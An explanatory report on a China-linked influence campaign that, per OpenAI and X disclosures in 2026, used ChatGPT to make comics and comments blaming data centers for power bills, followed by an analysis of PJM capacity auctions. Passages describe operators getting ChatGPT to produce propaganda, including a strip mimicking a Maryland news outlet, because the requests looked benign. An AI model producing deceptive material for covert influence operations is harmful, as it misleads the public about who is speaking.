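# Electricity Prices and the Power Grid as Themes of the China-Linked Campaign Against US Data Centers

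## What OpenAI and X disclosed, and how electricity is paid for

In 2026 two American technology companies reported that people apparently working from China had posed as Americans online and blamed data centers for the country's electricity bills. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, published its report in June, and X, Elon Musk's social network, followed in August. Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the new ones built for artificial intelligence (AI) use enormous amounts of power. TechSpot (2026) reported that a campus planned in Michigan is expected to need 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a nuclear power plant.

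OpenAI and X each described a covert influence operation, an organized attempt to sway opinion by people who hide who they are and whom they work for. Many real Americans were making the same complaint about their electricity bills, and neither company called it false. Determining who wrote the posts takes different evidence from determining whether the posts were accurate about electricity.

### OpenAI's report of June 2026

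On June 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts and published its findings in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), where PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. The operators of both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script generally used in mainland China, and reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, so users there need a VPN or a similar workaround.

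One group asked mainly for short English comments and images with the message that data centers and AI were increasing demand for electricity and that ordinary households were paying for it. The results then appeared on X accounts that OpenAI judged to be inauthentic, meaning that they misrepresented who ran them. OpenAI named this activity "Data Center Bandwagon". The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy with cartoons that were meant to show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. It also had ties to X accounts that spread a false story about stolen ChatGPT user data.

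A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026), dated the activity to late 2025 and early 2026. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, an OpenAI official told reporters that this was apparently the first time the company had seen a China-linked operation use its models in the data center debate. OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned in either group.

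### Who ran the data center accounts

OpenAI said the accounts in the data center campaign likely originated in China. It said their operators were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that did work for provincial-level governments, the tier directly below the national government.

The published evidence about who ran the accounts is uneven. The use of simplified Chinese and VPNs points to Chinese speakers hiding their location, but on its own it would also fit a Chinese speaker in Singapore or Vancouver. The operators' work reports are more informative. The operators had ChatGPT draft and polish these reports, which described their aims of building persistent, credible accounts, producing attractive visual content and staying ahead of the platforms' enforcement. They also uploaded a separate report on strategies for influencing public opinion and building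 accounts that would escape detection. One document dealt only with Facebook and covered backup accounts, invented everyday personas and the use of paid advertising alongside ordinary posts. Since hobbyists do not usually write progress reports, somebody was managing the operators, and they were probably being paid.

The same accounts also asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li", and tried to harass other Chinese political commentators. An American opponent of data centers would have had no reason to do this, and neither would a rival company that wanted to slow OpenAI down. OpenAI considered the harassment consistent with an operation that served the Chinese government's priorities, which seems fair.

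The second step, linking the team in China to a contractor with provincial clients, is harder for an outsider to check. OpenAI did not name the company or the provinces. It described the work reports but did not publish them, and it did not explain what in the reports or its own account data identified the employer. It also did not say that any government client had ordered the posts about electricity. It said the activity "appears consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports Party-state priorities". The contractor might have been filling an order, following a general brief to criticize the United States, or producing samples to win the next contract, and the published evidence does not show which.

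Commentators reported the finding differently. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favors sanctions on such contractors, described the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing". It also applied OpenAI's phrase "testing narratives against AI infrastructure" to Beijing, where OpenAI had written of "PRC-origin influence operators". This changes the meaning, since working for provincial clients is different from working for the national leadership. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation* said that OpenAI did not directly attribute either operation to the Chinese government or to people acting for it, which gives too little weight to the passage about provincial clients. Axios came closest to OpenAI's text, describing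 users whom OpenAI believed to have links to a Chinese government contractor.

OpenAI was more guarded about who ran the tariff group. The group's operators used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, which includes the police, and one of them called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. But OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and that "we firmly oppose any groundless attacks or smears against China".

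### X's statement of August 2026

X posted its own short disclosure on the night of Thursday, August 27, and Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026) quoted it in full. X's safety team had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts under common control, 200 of which were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy".

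The 200 accounts are 0.1 percent of the 200,000, and the two figures are easy to confuse. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who used to analyze networks of this kind at the Stanford Internet Observatory, complained that politicians were already replacing the smaller number with the larger one. She asked what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing. X did not say, nor did it say whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign against data centers or part of a much larger spam operation that covered many subjects. TechSpot guessed that the rest were posting about tariffs, but its only evidence was an analogy with the other group OpenAI reported.

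X's attribution is also less detailed than OpenAI's. The company wrote "suspected", named no operator and did not explain its reasons. It may have had good reasons, since a platform can see internet addresses, login patterns and device details that nobody else can. DiResta pointed out that such signals may justify confidence that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. When X was still called Twitter, it gave outside researchers the data from some of its takedowns so that they could test its conclusions, but this time it released only a handful of screenshots.

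Both companies also have a financial interest in data centers, as CyberScoop noted of OpenAI and Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* noted of Musk. That is a good reason to want the underlying data but a weak reason to think that the accounts were invented, particularly as OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind the opposition to data centers.

### Whether the two disclosures describe one operation

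The two disclosures overlap. At least two of the images that X chose as examples had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, as TechSpot noticed. OpenAI had also listed #capacityauction among the tags on the campaign's posts, and Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, spotted the same obscure tag in X's screenshots. He searched for it in a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts, found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 of the accounts, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Linvill called the disclosures "very, very clearly connected". DiResta thought that OpenAI had exposed what looked like part of the same network.

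Some of the activity X announced at the end of August was seven months old, and OpenAI had already described it. A reader of X's statement could easily have mistaken it for new activity.

The two companies may not have found the same thing. A search for one hashtag misses every account that did not use it, and 59 accounts out of 200 leave about 140 unexplained. Those could belong to the same contractor's team or equally to somebody else who drew on the same stock of 200,000 accounts, if the farm was a service with several customers. Outsiders cannot tell unless X publishes the account names or OpenAI names the company. The safest description is that the team OpenAI caught produced part of the material X found, and that nobody has shown who produced the rest.

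### The three themes

X listed three themes in the posts: that AI data centers drive up household electricity prices, that they strain the grid, and that their operators enrich themselves at the public's expense.

The disclosures from OpenAI and X both document the claim that data centers raise electricity bills, and this claim is central to OpenAI's. The operators OpenAI described wanted comments arguing that data centers increase peak demand, which raises prices in the power markets and, in turn, ordinary households' bills.

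Most of the evidence that the campaign described a strained grid comes from X. FDD wrote that some of the content OpenAI found warned of an overloaded grid and blackouts, but OpenAI's own description mentions rising peak demand and its cost, not overload or blackouts.

The claim about profiteering draws on both companies' disclosures. OpenAI found that the operators had added text to stock images of the electricity market to suggest that ordinary people were subsidizing AI infrastructure. X disclosed cartoons about who gains. Fox Business described one comic in X's screenshots, which was titled "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!" and had a line at the bottom about ratepayers, the customers who pay a utility's regulated charges.

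Bills can rise while the grid stays reliable, and the grid can come under strain without anyone profiting improperly, so a finding on one theme does not apply to the others. All three themes depend on how Americans pay for power, which is more complicated than it looks from a monthly bill.

### From the power plant to the household bill

Generators, the companies that own power plants, produce electricity. High-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and a utility delivers it the last few miles over local distribution wires and usually sends the bill. Because electricity is expensive to store in bulk, supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Regional grid operators do this balancing for about two-thirds of the country's electricity consumption and run the markets in which suppliers buy power. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities balance supply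 and demand themselves.

The largest grid operator is PJM Interconnection (PJM), which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory runs from New Jersey to the Chicago area and includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. Several of the posts Linvill recovered linked to local news about a PJM auction. PJM does not own power plants or bill households. Monitoring Analytics, an independent firm known in the industry as the market monitor, publishes reports on whether prices in PJM's markets are competitive.

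Suppliers pay the wholesale price for power in bulk, and households pay the retail price. Wholesale power is quoted by the megawatt-hour and retail power by the kilowatt-hour, which is a thousandth as much, so a wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour equals 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The retail price is normally well above the wholesale price because it also covers wires, repairs, billing and taxes. It also changes more slowly. Suppliers buy much of their power in advance, and state regulators review a utility's charges only at intervals, so a jump in wholesale prices may take months or years to reach household bills. How it reaches them depends on the state. In Maryland and Ohio, households can buy electricity from a competing supplier and have the utility only deliver it, while in West Virginia the utility both supplies and delivers it.

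Most of the money on a household electricity bill pays for energy, transmission, distribution and capacity. Energy is the electricity the household uses, measured in kilowatt-hours. Transmission covers the long-distance lines, at rates that federal regulators oversee. Distribution covers the local poles, wires and transformers, at rates that a state commission approves. The data center campaign was largely about capacity, the least familiar of the four.

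Capacity is the ability to supply power, or to cut demand, when the grid needs it. A plant that runs for only a few dozen hours in the hottest week of summer sells very little energy, but the region may depend on it in those hours, so PJM pays separately for its availability through a capacity auction. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need at its peak in a future year and adds a safety margin. Power plant owners, and customers willing to cut their use on request, then offer commitments at a price in dollars per megawatt-day (one megawatt available for one day). PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and all accepted sellers in a zone receive the same clearing price, even if they offered a lower one.

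An invented example shows how a large load, meaning a single customer such as a data center whose demand is big enough to affect grid planning, can raise the clearing price. Suppose three plants of 100 megawatts each offer their capacity at $50, $100 and $300 per megawatt per day. If the region needs 200 megawatts, the two cheaper plants are enough, the clearing price is $100, and the total cost is $20,000 a day. If new data centers raise the need by half, to 300 megawatts, the most expensive plant sets the price for all three, and the total cost rises to $90,000 a day, four and a half times as much. PJM's real auction is more complicated, with a sloping demand curve and, in recent rounds, a price cap, but added demand has the same kind of effect.

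Utilities and other suppliers pay for this capacity in proportion to their customers' use during the hours of peak demand, and pass the cost on to those customers. Few households see it as a separate charge on their bills because suppliers generally include it in the price per kilowatt-hour.

The January posts referred to PJM's auction for 2027/2028. TNW reported that it cleared at the cap, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and still left PJM short of its reliability target. At that price, a seller with 100 megawatts of accepted capacity collects about $12.2 million over the year. PJM's auction years begin in June, so households would not start paying this price until 17 months after the accounts posing as Americans posted about it.

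## How news reports about power prices became posts by fake Americans

The operators of the data center campaign took their material from the news. They picked a local report about a capacity auction, asked ChatGPT to turn it into a comic strip and some short comments in English, and posted the results on X through accounts that posed as Americans, with links to real news stories. OpenAI described this routine but didn't publish the prompts or name the newspaper. Reporters and researchers who looked at the links in the posts have since filled in some of the missing details, and one item can now be traced nearly from start to finish.

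### The newspaper article

On December 17, 2025, PJM announced the results of its capacity auction for the year beginning in June 2027. Twelve days later, the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a news site for the Maryland counties south of Washington, published *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025). The headline was slightly off about the year, but the article was sober and detailed. PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts, or 97 percent, of the increase. Stu Bresler, who was about to become PJM's chief operating officer, said that data centers' demand "continues to far outstrip new supply". The article added that higher auction prices typically raise household rates, though how much depends on the utility's rates and on state oversight.

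That article contained nearly the whole argument for blaming data centers for electricity bills, and a PJM executive backed the part about data centers.

Nobody has confirmed that the operators used this article. OpenAI mentioned only "a legitimate regional paper" and an unnamed power grid operator. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts* connected the posts to PJM based only on their subject. That was a reasonable guess, but New England, New York and the Midwest have capacity auctions too. Better evidence for PJM came in August, when X's examples showed the accounts promoting an article about data centers from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. Maryland is in PJM's territory. The January posts that Darren Linvill recovered also suggest a connection to PJM, since the auction in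 their links, according to TNW, was the one PJM held in December.

An earlier article on the same site would also fit, and it was better suited to propaganda. In July 2025 the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reported on PJM's previous auction, saying that most Marylanders' monthly bills would rise by $2 to $5 the following summer. The story included the phrase "death by a thousand cuts" for the accumulating charges, and an advocate, David Lapp, attributed most of the latest increase to data centers.

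The source is probably the December article rather than the July story. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, placed this one between roughly late 2025 and early 2026 and said the operators tried to latch onto news coverage, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* (2026). A team doing that in January is unlikely to have gone back to a story from July. Some doubt remains because a link in a post shows only what the operators wanted people to click, and they may have given ChatGPT another paper's report of the same auction.

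Nothing suggests that David Higgins II, who owns and publishes the Chronicle, was involved in the promotion. He told the Washington Free Beacon that his site had neither paid for nor authorized it, and had "no relationship with those accounts and no knowledge of who operates them".

### The instructions to ChatGPT

The operators wanted comic strips about the auction prices and comments to accompany them. They themselves supplied the argument for the comments, which was that data centers increase peak demand, which raises capacity prices and then household bills.

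Many people with no link to China were making the same argument that winter. After the December auction, the bulletin *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices* (2025) quoted Maryland's people's counsel, who represents the state's utility customers, on the "extraordinary costs being imposed on Maryland residential customers" for the sake of data centers. OpenAI's summary of the prompts closely resembles that official's argument. Whether the argument is correct depends on the facts of PJM's market, regardless of who repeated it.

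The Southern Maryland Chronicle had also reported details that complicate the argument. Gene Yaw, a Republican state senator from Pennsylvania, blamed high prices on policies that favored renewable energy and, in his view, led power plants to close before they were replaced. Two associations of power producers wanted governments to remove permitting and siting delays for new plants. Bresler listed reasons why the expected shortfall might shrink before 2027. The price had risen by only 1.3 percent since the previous auction because it had hit a cap. A ninefold jump had come two auctions earlier.

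OpenAI mentions none of this in its account of the prompts. The omission means little, since a cartoonist at an American newspaper would probably have cut the same material. A comic strip has room for one cause and one grievance, and the operators chose the cause that the PJM executive had put first.

ChatGPT had little reason to refuse the request, because a request for a cartoon about electricity prices looks much the same whether it comes from a contractor in China or a tenants' group in Baltimore. Only the accounts' other activity revealed the purpose. ChatGPT did refuse when the same team asked for personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying.

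OpenAI said it could not tell why the team used an American product, and noted that China's online influence work was supposed to favor Chinese models that operators can run on their own machines. Nimmo called the choice "particularly ironic", given the cartoons' subject. The team may have wanted better English and pictures.

### What the comics added

The strip that drew press attention shows a businessman with a cigar. Al Jazeera's *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres* describes him holding bags marked with dollar signs while a family reacts in shock to its electricity bill. The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, described what is presumably the same strip, with a tycoon "clutching bags of cash", and said someone had made it look like the work of a Maryland news outlet. In The Next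 Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), executives and robots have the money bags, and "ordinary people" pay for the AI boom.

The people in the December article are the PJM executive, Pennsylvania's governor, Senator Yaw and the power producers. The article mentions no tycoon and names no data center company. The operators or ChatGPT added the tycoon with the cigar, a stock figure in American political cartoons since the 19th century and later in Soviet ones.

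The figure with the money bags also doesn't fit a story about a capacity auction. The auction price goes to the owners of power plants and to customers who agree to cut their use. Data centers help pay it through their electricity suppliers. A cartoon about who receives the $333.44 per megawatt-day would have given the money bags to a power company. X described the figures in its examples as data center operators "enriching themselves at the public's expense". The auction result supports that description only with the further claim that these companies grow rich because other customers pay costs the companies ought to bear. The Chronicle had reported nothing about data center profits or who ought to pay.

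That further claim appears in the slogan on the comic that Fox Business described, "DATA CENTERS GET SUBSIDIZED WHILE WE FOOT THE BILL!" The December article contains neither the word "subsidy" nor an argument that data centers receive one. If new demand raises a price that everybody pays, including data centers, other customers are worse off, but that alone doesn't show a subsidy. Like many American opponents of data centers, the operators moved from a claim about prices to one about fairness, which needs different evidence.

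The family with the bill is closer to the source. The article described households only as customers of Pepco and the Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative whose rates would come under pressure, and it gave no figure for any of them, while the cartoon shows one upset family. As an illustration of the December auction, the scene is wrong only in its timing, because no household could yet have received a bill that included the new price. But earlier auctions had already raised the price of capacity, so it was plausible that a Maryland family would be upset by its bill in January 2026.

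More simply, the operators also had ChatGPT add text to stock pictures of the electricity market. OpenAI published one example, showing the original image of a data center beside the edited version that a likely inauthentic account had posted on X. The text added to such pictures made the same complaint about subsidies as the slogan on the comic. The operators contributed only this text, and the original pictures could also have illustrated an article in favor of data centers.

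The strip also imitated a Maryland outlet. A reader who was taken in would have thought that a local newsroom had drawn it, and would have trusted it as people tend to trust local news. If the operators intended this, they were impersonating a news organization as well as ordinary citizens. But it may have been an accident, since someone who pastes an article into ChatGPT and asks for a comic about it may well get the outlet's name in the picture. Either way, the strip misled readers about its origin, even if every statement about electricity in it was accurate.

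### The supposed Americans

Finally, the operators added a fake American speaker. The "we" in "WE FOOT THE BILL" implies that the person posting pays American power bills, but as far as OpenAI could tell, the operators were in China and paid no American utility.

OpenAI said the accounts that complained about electricity posed as "Americans from a variety of backgrounds", but it did not list those backgrounds. Its report does list identities the team invented for a different job: Chinese immigrants in the United States who were workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. The team used them to encourage a former Chinese police officer living in the United States to speak about the country's "dark side". That list is not evidence of who the accounts behind the electricity comics claimed to be.

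The job with the police officer and the harassment of Li Ying and other Chinese commentators show that electricity was one of several assignments. The operators also gave ChatGPT clerical work typical of an office that handles many accounts and subjects, including extracting usernames, adding or removing links, and arranging data for worksheets.

The team planned for its characters to mix lifestyle posts on Facebook with current affairs and professional content. But the accounts that Linvill found on X had each posted only two or three times before X suspended them, TNW reported, and many of the posts were little more than links to news stories. A stranger who clicked on a profile with three posts about a power auction would have found little to show whether its owner was real.

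The hashtags did not help. OpenAI recorded three on the campaign's posts: #datacenters, #capacityauction and #datacentersuccess. The first is ordinary enough, but #capacityauction is industry jargon that few householders angry about a bill would type. It would be a natural choice for someone who was working from an article about an auction and didn't know how Americans complain.

#datacentersuccess is stranger still, since it sounds like something from a trade fair. It might have been sarcasm, with the "success" belonging to the man with the cigar. The operators might have hoped to reach people who work in the industry, or ChatGPT might have suggested the tag and nobody on the team noticed that it contradicted the message. OpenAI listed it without comment. The last explanation seems the most likely, if only because a hurried team that worked in a second language would make exactly this sort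 of mistake.

### When the campaign ran and how much of it is public

Nimmo's dates cover the whole operation, and TechSpot gave the same range for the requests to ChatGPT. The posts that outsiders have dated fall in a much shorter period. Linvill's 90 posts were all from January 2026, and TNW said the campaign he uncovered ran for a few days. If the strip was based on the December 29 article, it dates from the last days of 2025 at the earliest.

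The longer and shorter periods are consistent. The team could have spent weeks on requests and accounts before it posted about the auction, or it could have posted about electricity earlier without the hashtag that Linvill searched for. PJM's announcement in mid-December gave the operators a fresh news story, and people who follow the headlines would be expected to post a burst of messages soon afterwards.

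Very few of the posts are public. OpenAI published a small set of screenshots and the before-and-after pair. X released a handful of examples, but Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that they had the same illustrations as those in OpenAI's report, so the two sets may overlap. By comparison, DiResta recalled that in October 2022 Twitter gave researchers 705,864 tweets from six networks it had linked to China and Iran.

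Linvill's 90 posts are a better sample than either company's, but they are also incomplete. At two or three posts each, the 59 accounts he identified would have produced 118 to 177 posts, so a fair number probably lacked the hashtag. He shared his spreadsheet with Business Insider, but TNW reported his findings without having reviewed it.

The way these posts were chosen is a bigger problem than their small number. OpenAI and X picked examples to illustrate their findings, and a search for #capacityauction will turn up posts about capacity auctions. Outsiders cannot tell what share of the campaign dealt with auctions, or whether Maryland was its main target or just the place where one convenient article appeared. The cartoons may be equally unrepresentative, since a company showing the public a propaganda campaign will prefer a striking image, such as a tycoon with a cigar, to a bare link.

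All the images described here are about money, and none shows a blackout. X listed strain on the grid among the accounts' claims, so that theme may have appeared mainly in text or in pictures that X did not release. Business Insider's *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* also mentioned posts on Facebook, but the screenshots that OpenAI and X published came from X.

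Some of the accounts may have posted outright falsehoods about data centers. Neither company reported any, but neither said it had checked the posts for accuracy.

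## Whether data centers raised household bills in the PJM region

The comics argue that data centers raise peak demand, which raises capacity prices and then household bills. In the PJM region, each of these steps holds from June 2025 onward. But data centers account for only part of the rise in bills, and most of the data centers that pushed up capacity prices did not yet exist when PJM held its auctions.

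### From a demand forecast to a household's bill

Each capacity auction uses a forecast for a delivery year, the 12 months starting in June when sellers must have their capacity available. Utilities report the large loads they expect to connect, which PJM reviews and adds to the forecast. For the year that begins in June 2028, PJM wanted 156,013 megawatts, including its safety margin, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

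PJM accepts capacity offers from cheapest to most expensive until supply meets a demand curve, which sets the most PJM will pay for each quantity of capacity. A zone can have a higher clearing price than its neighbors if the power lines into it cannot carry enough cheap capacity from elsewhere. In July 2026, PJM accepted 99 percent of the megawatts offered and still had less than it wanted, so the price reached the cap.

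In December 2024, Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, filed a complaint that the maximum price in PJM's auctions was unreasonable. The two sides agreed on a cap of roughly $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of roughly $175. These limits first applied to the auction for 2026/27, and PJM used them again in the next two auctions.

An invented example shows how one new customer can raise costs for all the others. Suppose a region needs 100 megawatts and the price settles at $50 per megawatt-day, for a total of $5,000 a day. A data center then adds 5 megawatts of demand, and the only plant left to supply it will not sell for less than $300. Everyone pays the new price of $300, and the daily total rises by $26,500, to $31,500. The data center pays $1,500 of that increase, and existing customers pay the other $25,000 for the same 100 megawatts as before. A $200 cap would have spared them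 part of that cost, but the plant would not have sold at that price, and the region would have been 5 megawatts short.

NRG (2025), a large electricity supplier, explains that a business customer's capacity charge is the final capacity rate in the customer's zone multiplied by the customer's "peak load contribution", which is its share of demand when the whole region's demand is highest. The same calculation works for a household. At a price of $269.92 per megawatt-day, or about 27 cents per kilowatt-day, a home that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak, perhaps because its air conditioner is running on a hot afternoon, has a capacity cost of about $24 for 30 days.

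### The auctions from 2024/25 to 2028/29

PJM's own results for five auctions appear below, along with the monthly charge they imply for the 3-kilowatt household.

| Delivery year (from June) | Results announced | Clearing price per MW-day | Total (billions) | 3 kW for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | $28.92 | $2.2 | $2.60 |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 | $24.29 |
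| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 | $29.63 |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 | $30.01 |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 | $29.25 |

The prices are for most of the region. In 2025/26 some zones paid more, including the one around Baltimore, where the price was $466.35.

Nearly all of the increase came from the July 2024 auction, which added about $22 a month to the 3-kilowatt household's bill from June 2025. The later auctions added about $5 and then left the charge almost unchanged, because the cap limited prices. PJM estimated that without the cap, the July 2026 auction would have cleared at $554.72, and at $776.69 in the Chicago area. At those prices, the household would have paid about $50 a month, or $70 in the Chicago area.

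The size of the increase also depends on the starting year, because capacity was unusually cheap in 2024/25. The price has risen more than elevenfold since then, but it has roughly doubled since 2018/19, when capacity cost $164.77, or about $15 a month for the same household. Both comparisons are accurate, so someone can choose between them to alarm people or calm them. The fairer comparison for a family is probably with the low bills it remembers from 2024/25.

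Part of the jump in the auction total from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion came from the Dominion zone joining the auction, not from higher prices. The zone, which includes northern Virginia and its data centers, had arranged its capacity outside the auction until 2025/26. PJM (2025) also warned in December that not all customers pay the clearing price, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. The $16.4 billion total is the clearing price times the quantity, so customers actually pay less than that.

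### The market monitor's reruns

Prices could rise for other reasons while data centers multiply, so PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, separates the causes by simulating the auction again with one thing changed. To estimate the effect of data centers, it removes their megawatts from PJM's demand forecast, clears the auction again and attributes the difference between the new total cost and the actual one to data centers. *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) contains the second set of these simulations for the July 2024 auction. The data center simulation came in the seventh set, which the American Public Power Association described in 2025.

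Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38 percent, to data centers. Over four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, 46 percent of the total. It also lists how many megawatts of data centers PJM had included in each forecast, which the table shows alongside the cost of each auction.

| Delivery year | Existing data centers (MW) | Expected additions (MW) | Cost attributed (billions) | Share of auction total |
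|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 3,273 | 4,654 | $9.3 | 63% |
| 2026/27 | 4,101 | 7,892 | $7.3 | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 4,053 | 13,018 | $6.5 | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 5,034 | 16,436 | $6.3 | 38% |

The figures for 2026/27 and 2027/28 come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported the 2025/26 figure.

The table shows data center demand nearly tripling while the cost attributed to it fell by a third. The price cap explains much of this, because further demand could not raise the price once it reached the cap. Monitoring Analytics calculated that the December 2025 auction would have cost $26.3 billion under the demand curve PJM had originally proposed, and a rerun against that total would have attributed far more of the cost to data centers. Under the cap, the extra demand mainly led to a shortfall in supply, which affects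 grid reliability more than bills.

The other reason is that something besides data centers also pushed up the price of capacity. The cost not attributed to data centers grew from $5.4 billion in 2025/26 to about $10.1 billion in 2028/29.

These reruns are the best public evidence on the question, but removing data centers from the forecast does not show how power plant owners would have behaved if the data centers had never come. PJM likewise acknowledges that it does not know how offers would have changed in the auction it simulated without the cap. If capacity had stayed as cheap as $28.92, some owners would probably have closed more plants, and the price would have recovered eventually. The market monitor also thinks supply would have tightened without data centers, but slowly, RTO Insider reported. The $29.4 billion figure is therefore a decent estimate of what data centers added over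 a few years, but a poor guide to what they would add over twenty.

The monitor also wants PJM to move data centers out of the ordinary auction and into a separate one in which they would pay for their own capacity, and attributing a large cost to them helps that case. But PJM, which has often quarreled with its monitor, also points to data centers. In its *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report*, PJM blamed the shortfall on an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain problems.

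### Why the three-auction totals differ

Several published totals seem to contradict each other. In January 2026 Utility Dive, a trade news site, reported that data centers had added $21.3 billion over three auctions. In March the market monitor's annual report gave the total for the same three auctions as $23.1 billion. By July the total was $29.4 billion.

The $21.3 billion figure covers only the data centers that PJM expected to appear, above those already running. The $23.1 billion figure covers both existing and expected data centers. Adding the $6.3 billion from July 2026 to $23.1 billion gives $29.4 billion, so those two totals use the same definition. Because the $21.3 billion figure uses a narrower one, the $8.1 billion difference between it and $29.4 billion is not the cost of the latest auction.

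Existing data centers made up between about a quarter and two-fifths of the data center demand in those forecasts but added only $1.8 billion to the cost, raising it from $21.3 billion to $23.1 billion. The split was more extreme in the December 2025 auction. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion related to data centers not yet built.

The conclusion that expected data centers made the difference holds even if the order of subtraction is reversed. The order could in principle matter, because once a rerun has removed enough demand to end a shortage, removing more saves little. But PJM fell 6,517 megawatts short of its target in that auction, and existing data centers accounted for only 4,053 megawatts of the forecast. Without them PJM would still have been short, and the price would probably have stayed at or near the cap.

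### Paying for buildings that do not exist

The comics did not distinguish between existing data centers and planned ones. A reader in Maryland would naturally have pictured a data center already operating nearby and raising the neighbors' bills through the electricity it used. The auction evidence suggests instead that households have been paying more largely because utilities told PJM that many more data centers were coming.

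PJM buys capacity in advance, so its costs normally include supply for data centers that have not been built. If PJM waited for a data center to open before looking for a power plant to serve it, it would be too late. The data centers that were unbuilt in January 2026 had until June 2027 or later to open, and the cost of securing supply for them was real even before they opened.

Some proposed data centers never open, because developers often approach several utilities about one project, or drop a project when they can't get financing or a local permit. After the December 2025 auction, the market monitor complained of "extreme uncertainty in the load forecasts" and questioned what it meant to clear an auction based on them. If PJM buys capacity for a data center that never opens, the region's other customers pay for it. In July 2026, Utility Dive reported the argument of Joseph Bowring, the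 monitor's president, that a separate auction would remove this risk because data centers would sign 15-year contracts for their own supply.

Recent news has strengthened the case for doubting the forecasts. PJM had planned a special "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to cover the expected shortfall. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that by November 2026 utilities had cut their forecasts for large loads, and that analysts at the bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 megawatts. A cut of that size shows how much of the demand behind these auctions depends on plans that companies can change in a few months. It does not prove that customers overpaid in July, because a market with only a slight shortfall might also have hit the price cap.

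The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's official advocate for utility customers, had already asked PJM's board to prevent excessive prices in the next auction. Its letter, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), cited stricter checks on large-load forecasts and the growing difficulty of getting local approval for data centers. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*, reported that state advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November to delay the auction, planned for December, until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

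### Retirements, slow construction and PJM's own rules

A shortage depends on supply as well as demand, and several plausible explanations for the high prices focus on supply.

Old plants have been closing. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 auctions, the coal capacity on offer fell by 3,541 megawatts, mainly because owners planned to shut plants down. New plants have been slow to replace them. The July auction attracted only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, even though the price was more than eleven times the 2024/25 price. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission said in September 2026 that data centers and electrification had rapidly increased demand, while retirements and slow construction had reduced supply.

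People disagree about why construction is slow. Developers have long blamed the wait for PJM's permission to connect to the grid. PJM (2025) replied that it had already approved more than 46,000 megawatts of projects that remained unbuilt, and it blamed permits, supply chains and the projects' finances. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (State of New Jersey, 2026), New Jersey's regulators wrote that investors hesitate because they cannot tell how many data centers will be built or what rules PJM will adopt next. If the regulators are right, proposed data centers that may never be built raise prices both by increasing the demand forecast and by discouraging investment in new power plants.

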